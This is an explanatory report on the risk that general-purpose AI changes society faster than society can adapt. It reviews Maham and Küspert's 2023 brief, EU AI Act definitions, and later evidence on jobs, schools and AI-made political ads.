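# General-purpose AI changing society faster than society can adapt

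## What Maham and Küspert claimed in 2023

General-purpose AI models can handle many kinds of task, and other developers can build their own products on them. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, powered the chatbot ChatGPT, and outside firms used it for language-learning apps, coding assistants and visual aids for blind people. Many fears about such models concern mistakes they might make or crimes people might commit with them. Another fear is that people and organisations may adopt the technology faster than labour markets, schools, public debate and private habits can adjust, which could do harm even where the technology works as its makers intended.

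In their brief *Governing General Purpose AI*, published on 20 July 2023, Maham and Küspert listed this as one of nine risks and called it "Disruptions from Outpaced Societal Adaptation". Pegah Maham was then project director for AI and data science at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank that works on technology and society. Sabrina Küspert was a fellow there and had already written about the chain of firms from a model's developer to its end users.

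At that time the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered AI systems with an intended purpose, and a model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with direct rules for general-purpose models. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach that autumn, and the negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

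Maham and Küspert's brief came out between Parliament's vote and the autumn dispute. They wanted policymakers to see the whole range of risks before the text was final, and they argued that even a strong Act would not be enough on its own. They defined general-purpose models as those "designed for generality of their output" with a wide range of possible applications. The legal definition is similar. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many downstream products.

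### Nine risks in three groups

Maham and Küspert sorted their nine risks by source. Risks from unreliability arise because nobody, including the developers, can fully predict or control what a model does. They put discrimination and stereotypes, misinformation and privacy violations, and accidents in this group. Misuse risks come from people with bad intentions and cover cyber crime, biosecurity threats, and politically motivated misuse such as disinformation and surveillance.

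The systemic risks come from the concentration of AI development in a few companies and the rapid integration of their models into everyday life. Economic power may concentrate in those companies and widen inequality. The values that a few developers build into their models may reach so many users that people's opinions become more alike. Society may also fail to adapt in time.

Maham and Küspert state that misuse and systemic risks remain "even if a model is entirely trustworthy and reliable". This applies to outpaced adaptation. If a chatbot writes a sound, accurate essay for an honest student who sees nothing wrong in using it, the model has not failed and nobody has abused it, yet the school can no longer tell from a take-home essay what the student knows. Better engineering would not help, and might make things worse, since people will probably adopt a dependable tool sooner than an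 erratic one. Maham and Küspert warn that their categories overlap, and the overlap matters for some of their own examples.

### The argument from speed

Maham and Küspert make their case for outpaced adaptation in about two pages. They begin by granting that general-purpose AI, as a tool for automation, could be "a major opportunity". Some experts compare it with the steam engine, the railway and electricity, which did a great deal of good during the industrial revolution. But Maham and Küspert add that new technologies usually disrupt society to some degree as they spread, and that general-purpose AI may do the same.

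The comparison supports the claims that AI's effects could be very large and that a beneficial technology can still be disruptive. It does not show that AI will spread too fast for society to adapt. Maham and Küspert's only source for the comparison is a 2019 article on AI and the future of work, written three years before ChatGPT.

Maham and Küspert write that the current speed and scale of adoption might not leave much time to "understand and react to societal disruptions". Governments, schools and families have to notice what is changing before they can do something about it. Elsewhere in the brief, Maham and Küspert report that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch, and that one market map listed about 300 applications on top of general-purpose models in January 2023 and over 800 by July. In the pages on adaptation, the supporting footnote cites rising investment,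 research and demand for AI skills. Those are signs of a booming industry but weak evidence of how quickly ordinary people were changing their habits, and better adoption figures only came later.

The full argument is that fast adoption leaves little time to understand the change, so society responds late or not at all, and people suffer harm that a timely response would have reduced. This is clearest for work. Maham and Küspert report that even researchers who are optimistic about AI and jobs warn that society may be slow to set up retraining and social safety nets, and that wage inequality may grow as a result. The same automation would hurt fewer people if it were spread over more years or if retraining were already running.

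### The examples of 2023

Maham and Küspert stress that AI could for the first time replace "high-skill" or "knowledge" work. They mention music, art and journalism alongside customer service and administration, but grant that the size of the effect is uncertain. They add that copyright law was unclear on training data and AI-generated works, although a model could easily imitate a living artist's style. The copyright example fits their thesis well because the technology was in use before the rules were settled. The point about skilled jobs mostly concerns what the models can do, and it bears on adaptation only if the replacement happens quickly.

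Their most immediate example is education. Some institutions quickly banned ChatGPT, fearing plagiarism and a loss of critical thinking, and teachers struggled to tell students' work from a machine's. The European University Association instead argued for adapting teaching so that students could use the technology well. Maham and Küspert warn that without proper instruction, students may enter a changing job market ill prepared. They also discuss AI tutors, which Duolingo and Khan Academy were already piloting, and which raise questions about access, fairness and the loss of human contact in teaching.

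The mental health examples are harder to interpret. Games and other products that compete for attention might become more addictive with personalised AI content. Some users had formed romantic attachments to AI companions and were heartbroken when a company changed the product. A man had reportedly died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot. Maham and Küspert expect psychological dependence to grow as models become more human-like.

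It is unclear how far such cases support a claim about speed, since a person could become dependent on a companion chatbot even in a society that had adopted the technology slowly. Maham and Küspert also use the same suicide earlier in the brief as an example of harm from misinformation, which they place under unreliability. One case can illustrate two risks, as they acknowledge when discussing their categories. But to treat it as evidence of outpaced adaptation, readers would need to know what a better-prepared society would have had in place, such as crisis safeguards or trained clinicians, which the brief does not discuss.

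Maham andKüspert name public discourse as a fourth area in the opening summary of their argument, but they never discuss it in the argument itself. They come closest in other parts of the map, in the passages on disinformation, misinformation and echo chambers. Readers therefore have to work out what it would mean for public debate to adapt too slowly.

### A risk that makes the others worse

Maham and Küspert conclude that risks from unreliability, misuse and the other systemic risks are all greater because the technology is progressing rapidly, which makes the necessary adaptations difficult. This may be their most important point, since it means that outpaced adaptation, one of the nine risks they list, also makes the others worse. For instance, if criminals get better tools for fraud each year, banks and their customers have less time to learn one set of tricks before the next arrives.

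In this sentence, Maham and Küspert also shift slightly, from mostly discussing how fast people start using the models to discussing how fast the models improve. Either can happen quickly without the other. Schools may have to cope with millions of students who start using a chatbot that hasn't changed, while a bank's security team may face a model that only a few attackers use but that is much more capable than the last one.

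Maham and Küspert had decent evidence for the speed of progress. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that AI would reach 13% accuracy on a set of mathematical problems by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. A history of AI published in early 2021 described writing interesting stories as "nowhere near solved", about two years before models could do it. If specialists misjudged the pace that badly, education ministries could hardly have planned for it.

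### Remedies and gaps

The brief has no separate list of remedies for outpaced adaptation. For the map as a whole, the authors suggest policies to accompany the AI Act:

- teaching both politicians and ordinary citizens about AI
- economic redistribution
- an industrial policy that favours trustworthy systems
- money for research into the safety and ethics of AI
- agreements between countries that take account of AI's effects worldwide

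Education and redistribution bear most directly on adaptation. Education could shorten the time people need to understand the change, and redistribution could soften the losses of those it hurts. The list includes no explicit proposal to slow adoption. Maham and Küspert also doubted that industry would manage these risks adequately by itself. They noted that the Act would not apply for another two to three years, a delay that illustrates their worry that AI could change society faster than society can adapt.

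The brief gives no way to tell whether adaptation is falling behind. Maham and Küspert offer no measure of adaptation to compare with the user numbers. They do not say how fast "overly rapid" is, and they give no probability for the outcome. This makes the claim hard to refute, because someone can always blame trouble after fast adoption on society being outpaced, or say that the trouble has yet to arrive if none appears. Maham and Küspert were mapping risks for a political debate and admit that predictions here cannot be certain, so it would be unfair to demand a forecasting model from them. But they also urge policymakers to weigh and prioritise the risks, and they provide little information for doing so in this case.

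### What "systemic" means in EU law and in later research

Maham and Küspert use "systemic" for risks that come from the concentrated development and rapid integration of general-purpose AI. The word can mislead because in finance it usually refers to the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, as Uuk and colleagues point out in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), and the AI Act uses it in a third sense.

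Under Article 3(65), in the European Commission's text, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

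This definition does not mention change that outpaces society's ability to adapt. The phrase about society as a whole is broad enough to include it, but the condition on capabilities may exclude it. A cheap model two years behind the frontier can disrupt homework in thousands of schools, and that harm is hardly specific to the most advanced models. One could reply that new capabilities at the frontier set off each wave of adoption. The wording leaves unclear whether such harms meet the condition.

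The term "systemic risk" in EU law also covers some risks that the 2023 map puts under misuse. If a model helped someone carry out a biological attack, Maham and Küspert would classify this as misuse, but under EU law it can be a systemic risk.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its safety rules are for a small group of companies, which the chairs who led the drafting assumed would number about 5 to 15. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four systemic risks, which do not include outpaced adaptation: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

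Parts of the idea appear elsewhere in the chapter. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. Signatories agree to consider current adoption rates when they identify risks. The chapter also lists "high velocity", the possibility that a risk materialises faster than it can be mitigated, among the features that can help make a risk systemic. This is close to Maham and Küspert's final sentence, in which speed aggravates other dangers. But the chapter does not list their separate risk, that society adapts too slowly, as a risk in its own right.

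That may be partly because the Code places duties on the companies that make models. Hugging Face, in its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft, objected that focusing only on the model and ignoring its context could handle some systemic risks badly. The final chapter does name the vulnerability of the social environment as a possible source of risk. But a developer can test a model for dangerous knowledge of pathogens much more easily than it can find out whether a country's schools are ready for the model, and it cannot make them ready.

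The result is similar in the academic literature. Uuk and colleagues selected 86 of 1,781 documents and drew up 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. None is outpaced adaptation, although Maham and Küspert's brief was one of eight works the team consulted when choosing search terms. The team's introduction cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre on labour disruption that comes faster than society can reasonably adjust. The taxonomy puts labour disruption under economy, and lasting changes to norms and relationships under irreversible change. Governance covers the difficulty of overseeing a fast-moving technology, and "rapid development outpacing regulation" is one of 50 sources of risk. That source concerns only laws, whereas Maham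 and Küspert were also worried about teachers, workers and people who had grown attached to a chatbot. The omission is weak evidence against Maham and Küspert's claim, because the taxonomy is a first version from a rapid review and the team did not judge how plausible any of the risks were.

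## Why the speed of change can cause harm

Maham and Küspert's argument involves three speeds: how fast AI models improve, how fast people and organisations adopt them, and how fast society adapts. Good figures now exist for the first two. Adaptation is harder to measure because it consists of new laws, redesigned courses, retraining and changed habits, which have no common unit.

### How fast models, users and laws are moving

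METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks improvement by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Most of these tasks involve software, so these results are a poor guide to how fast models are improving at teaching or nursing.

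More than a billion people now use AI. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, written about two years after ChatGPT's launch, people had taken up AI faster than most technologies in history. Adoption at work is slower. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown.

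Major legislation takes years, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out. The AI Act took more than two years to get from first draft to political compromise. If METR's trend held, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Even specialists have trouble keeping up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the previous edition of Bengio's report needed two extra updates in 2025 because capabilities were advancing too fast for its yearly cycle.

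When AI changes society faster than society can adapt, the speed itself causes harm only if people lose something they would have kept had the same change happened more slowly. Economists have analyzed this most carefully for jobs.

### The same change at two speeds

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models what happens when a machine becomes able to do certain jobs more cheaply than people. Pay in those jobs falls to the cost of the machine, and keeps falling as the machine gets cheaper. Pay elsewhere rises because the economy has become more productive. The workers in the disrupted jobs also gain in the long run, once they have moved to other work, but moving takes time because they have to find an opening and may need new skills.

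In the model, these workers leave at a constant rate *a*, so the share still in the disrupted jobs after *t* years is exp(−*at*). For routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and factory work, Lehr and Restrepo estimate *a* at 2.7% a year. At that rate, 87% of the workers remain after 5 years, 76% after 10 and 51% after 25.

Suppose automation will eventually cut pay in these jobs by a third, whether this takes 5 years or 25. If the full cut arrives within 5 years, it affects 87 of every 100 original workers. If it takes 25 years, it affects 51, because the other 49 have already left for jobs where pay is rising. Those who stay have also had many more years of better pay in which to save.

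Lehr and Restrepo inferred the 2.7% rate from wages rather than by counting job changes. By 2007, the wages of people who had held routine jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less than those of comparable workers. This was about 70% of the total relative fall in pay for routine occupations, so most of these workers had evidently not moved to better jobs. The full model also includes generational turnover of 2% a year, since young people can start their careers elsewhere. With both rates, about 31% of the original positions would still have someone stuck in them after 25 years.

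The estimate predates generative AI, and the rate could be different now. A translator may find new work faster than a machine operator did in 1990, or more slowly if AI is disrupting related occupations at the same time. But slow movement does not seem limited to routine jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate a rate of 1.8% a year for American workers who faced competition from Chinese imports and 3% for Colombian workers after a sudden trade reform in 1990.

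A technology that benefits society can still leave some workers worse off for decades. In the model, automation lowered the incomes of workers in disrupted jobs by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and those incomes did not recover until 2025. The workers' welfare fell by 1–3% over the whole period, depending on how well they could borrow and share risks, while everyone else's rose by 8%. Welfare here means the change in consumption that would leave people equally well off.

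### Slower adoption and slower invention

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the best policy would have been a temporary tax on automation technology of 7.5–10% in the first decade, phased out afterwards. Their range across all scenarios is 7–16%. By making machines more expensive, the tax would keep pay up in the disrupted jobs while most of the workers were still in them. As workers left those jobs, the tax would help fewer of them, so it should eventually fall to zero. In the versions of the model where workers can save, the best tax is high enough to keep the technology out entirely for about five years, which gives workers time to prepare.

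The model does not support a simple case for slowing AI down. Lehr and Restrepo also tested what would have happened if the technology itself had advanced 50% more slowly, with no tax. Welfare across the whole population would have been 0.42% lower. For Chinese imports, slower progress by the exporters would have lowered it by 0.05%.

Slowing change with a small tax does less harm than slowing invention. The tax mainly discourages uses of the machine that were barely worthwhile, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower invention makes every use of the machine less productive and raises no revenue. With the best taxes in place, faster progress always increases welfare in the model.

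This is a serious objection to the idea that society would be better off if AI developers worked more slowly, but it is weaker for AI than for the cases that Lehr and Restrepo studied. They find that, without taxes, faster progress is most likely to help when workers move quickly, when the affected workers do not fall far behind the others, and when the technology improves slowly at first. General-purpose AI does not meet the last condition. Their model also covers only pay and prices, so it cannot show whether schools or regulators would benefit from more time.

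Even in the model, the government would have no reason to tax the machines if it could identify the workers who lost out and pay them directly. Lehr and Restrepo doubt that this is practical. The United States had a programme for workers hurt by trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income those workers lost.

### Why firms might automate too fast

Companies might not hold back from automating jobs, even though the workers who lose them are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains that each firm keeps everything it saves by automating, while its competitors bear most of the resulting loss of sales.

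In the paper's illustrative example, a task costs 100 with a human worker and 30 with AI, so automating it saves 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of 70. The worker would have spent half of this on the industry's own products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that automates bears only 5 of the 35. The firm compares its saving of 70 with its own loss of 5, although the industry as a whole loses seven times as much.

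Firms in the model automate only some of their tasks, because each further task is harder to hand over. With these numbers, each of the seven firms automates 65% of its tasks, but all would make more profit if they all stopped at 35%. With a very large number of firms, the share rises to 70%, twice the best level. Firms that foresee this still automate too much, because automating more raises each firm's own profit whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement to stop earlier would therefore collapse, and only a monopolist would stop at the best level.

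The result depends on strong assumptions. The basic model has identical firms, a single industry, fixed wages and only one period, and the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the problem usually changes in size but remains. It disappears, however, if workers fully replace their lost income, and if they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. The model also has no central bank that could respond to falling demand by cutting interest rates.

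The model covers only one period, so it shows how much firms automate but not how fast. Speed still matters indirectly because it affects the share of lost income that workers recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect this share to rise over time as people retrain and new occupations appear, so a sudden wave of layoffs would do more damage than the same number spread over many years. They present the trap as a structural vulnerability and do not claim that it is already operating. Its clearest sign would be profits falling while firms lay off many workers, which they say would require faster and larger job losses than have occurred so far.

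### If AI speeds up AI research

The pace may change if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined when this could become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. By their rough calculation, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9%. That estimate is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, but the researchers think the effect is increasing.

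Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of technological change, for example in the labour market. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, this happens because fewer workers have moved to other jobs by the time the full change arrives. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind, and that political elites might use a temporary surge in power to capture institutions. There would also be less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

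These are conjectures, and the paper's equations do not include transition costs or institutions. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration would probably be confined at first to areas such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Most of the economy might then change much more slowly than readers would expect from headlines about AI research.

### The argument that society changes slowly anyway

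Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. If adoption depends on these changes, it cannot run far ahead of society's ability to adapt.

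Electricity is a precedent for slow adaptation to a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines. This also required different training and hiring, and it gave workers more autonomy.

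Safety concerns also slow adoption. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the regulation that follows, to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

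"AI as Normal Technology" argues that user numbers exaggerate the change. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached just 20% of adults after three years on the market, but a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free. The comparison therefore does not prove that AI is becoming part of daily life faster than computers did.

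The 2026 figures fit this argument quite well if one separates access, occasional use and deep reorganisation. Access has spread extremely fast. Occasional use at work is common, but fewer than a third of the US employees who use AI at work use it daily. Deep reorganisation still seems rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. McKinsey's 37% is higher, but it covers any effect on profit, even a small one.

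Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention an exception, the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Executives may have other reasons for layoffs, and one firm doesn't establish a trend. Still, a few years of data cannot confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about decades, and today's models are far more capable than those of early 2025, when they made the forecast.

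A larger problem is that their argument works best where the organisation that has to adapt also decides whether to adopt the technology. A hospital that distrusts a diagnostic tool can refuse to buy it. But a school does not decide whether its students use chatbots at home, and a bank does not decide whether criminals use them for fraud. In such cases, the institution's slowness prolongs the harm without slowing adoption. The harm also does not require heavy use, since a student can get an essay written in a few minutes, which would barely register in a count of hours.

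Narayanan and Kapoor have never claimed that AI's effects would be small or easy to manage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He does not expect a laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work suddenly, but he does expect jobs to change radically and a lot of adaptation to be necessary.

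The latest reply from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), announced a new research organisation. They still believe that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. But they also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. They therefore disagree with Maham and Küspert much more about how much time there is than about whether institutions are ready.

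## What has happened in work, schools, public debate and private life

More than three years ago, Maham and Küspert named four areas where society might fail to keep up with AI. In any of these areas, an institution can adapt too slowly without causing much harm, and some harm can have little to do with the speed of change. The evidence is also very uneven. Economists have studied the payrolls of millions of workers, but hardly anyone has measured how AI-generated campaign ads affect voters.

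### Work

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees in total. The researchers ranked occupations by "exposure", roughly the share of tasks that language models could affect, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

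Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines are largest where people hand tasks over to AI instead of working alongside it.

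Total employment in these firms still rose by about 6%. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), 22- to 25-year-olds made up only 7.4% of the workers in a similar ADP sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly found no visible effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for beginners in exposed occupations.

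The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025, so it has widened. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13% and 16%, but those figures came from models that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, so comparing them with the 19% would exaggerate the growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP records.

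One rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. A large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work, considered separately, predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires. When both are in the same model, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. An effect from remote work is plausible because beginners learn from the people around them and are harder to supervise at a distance.

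Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, and the gap they found persisted. The two teams measured different things, and the share of hires that go to juniors can fall while the number of juniors holds steady. Remote work also does not obviously explain why the gap kept widening into 2026, or why it is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But Lambert and Schindler have direct evidence that firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021–2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

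Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for rising unemployment in AI-exposed occupations. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used American unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. Once they allowed for higher interest rates affecting exposed occupations more than others, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more. Insurance records miss graduates who have never had a job, so they also studied over 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also appeared before ChatGPT's release.

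These results make it hard to argue that AI began to reduce employment in November 2022. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI is affecting jobs now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers in jobs exposed to AI had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have kept falling behind since, long after interest rates peaked.

Studies differ on whether firms that use AI employ fewer junior workers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They found that employment of young people fell in exposed occupations, but that workplaces encouraging chatbot use did not account for the decline. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. In the United States, Hosseini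 Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They counted firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate AI, which may select unusually committed companies.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the American gap had already reached 15% by July 2025. Comparing adopters with other firms can also miss some effects, since an employer that expects AI to improve soon might stop hiring trainees before adopting it.

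The newest test concerns people who finished university in 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's household survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August. Unemployment among these graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This was also true when the researchers included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

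The finding is directly relevant to Maham and Küspert's claim. Students who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed and graduated in the summer of 2026. If fast change harms people who prepared for a different job market, this class should be among the first affected. However, unemployment is a crude measure, because a computer science graduate working in a café counts as employed.

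Studies of pay also disagree. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed American occupations after ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Azar and colleagues that found starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3% in exposed firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because earnings in an occupation can rise simply because it has fewer beginners.

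Companies that use AI most heavily may show how work will change elsewhere. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the AI developer's hiring than before. By August its AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Its managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment when they hire, which tends to favour experienced people. Anthropic sells AI and is not a typical employer, but it has had more opportunity than most to reorganise around the technology.

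Some people are already changing their career plans. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The respondents had not lost their jobs, and people who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. But mathematicians may leave because of what they expect AI to do, and no payroll study would attribute those departures to AI.

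Governments have done little that matches the scale of these worries. In the United States, the programme for workers hurt by trade, which might have served as a model, stopped taking new applications in July 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Singapore has added income support, and since April 2025 has offered people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they search or train. The scheme is for unemployment in general and does little for people who have never been hired.

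None of these studies tests whether slower change would have helped. The drop in hiring of young people partly fits the reallocation economists would hope for, because employment of the same age group grew in less exposed occupations. But the published headcounts do not show whether the people who missed out on software jobs found work elsewhere, or at what pay. The answer may take years to appear in the data, as it did with electricity. Brookings adds in *Research on AI and the labor market* that conclusions about one generation of models could quickly become obsolete.

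### Schools

Students adopted chatbots faster than schools could form a position on them. The Pew Research Center found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, twice the share in 2023.

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, has changed course twice. In January 2023 it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. It reversed the block in May, when the chancellor, David Banks, wrote that the initial fear had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. On 2 September 2026 a new mayor and chancellor announced a moratorium. *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (Klein, 2026) describes it as part of a growing national movement.

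New York City's new school policy is a one-year "pause" on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). It affects about 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's students. High schools may use AI in limited ways, such as teaching how it works, and there are exceptions for disabled students and English learners. Teachers may not use it for grading. Families learned of the policy about a week before term, and the city had not yet made clear which tools it covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

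Los Angeles went further and announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). The two largest American districts were restricting AI nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch. A school system may reasonably change a policy because it has learned something, but New York reversed its policy in 2023 after four months, too soon for anyone to have measured how chatbots affected learning.

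Good evidence on how AI affects learning is still scarce. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 (3%) could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

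*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary chatbot and others used a version that offered hints designed by teachers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse on the exam than students who had never had it. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

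The case for speed as a cause is quite strong here. The harm depends on how students use chatbots, which teachers can influence, but students had them long before teachers knew which uses to encourage. More time would have allowed more trials like the Turkish one before chatbots became a habit. There is still no measure of how much learning students have lost outside experiments, and a 17% drop on one exam in one school is too narrow a result to estimate the loss across a generation.

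### Public debate

Spending on AI-generated political ads in the 2026 American midterms was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024, according to a count in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). The multiple makes the rise sound more dramatic than it was, because it implies that spending in 2024 was only about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran about 90% of the ads.

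The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). More than 70% of them did not disclose this to viewers. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The 70% figure covers both kinds, so it does not show how many of the videos were deceptive.

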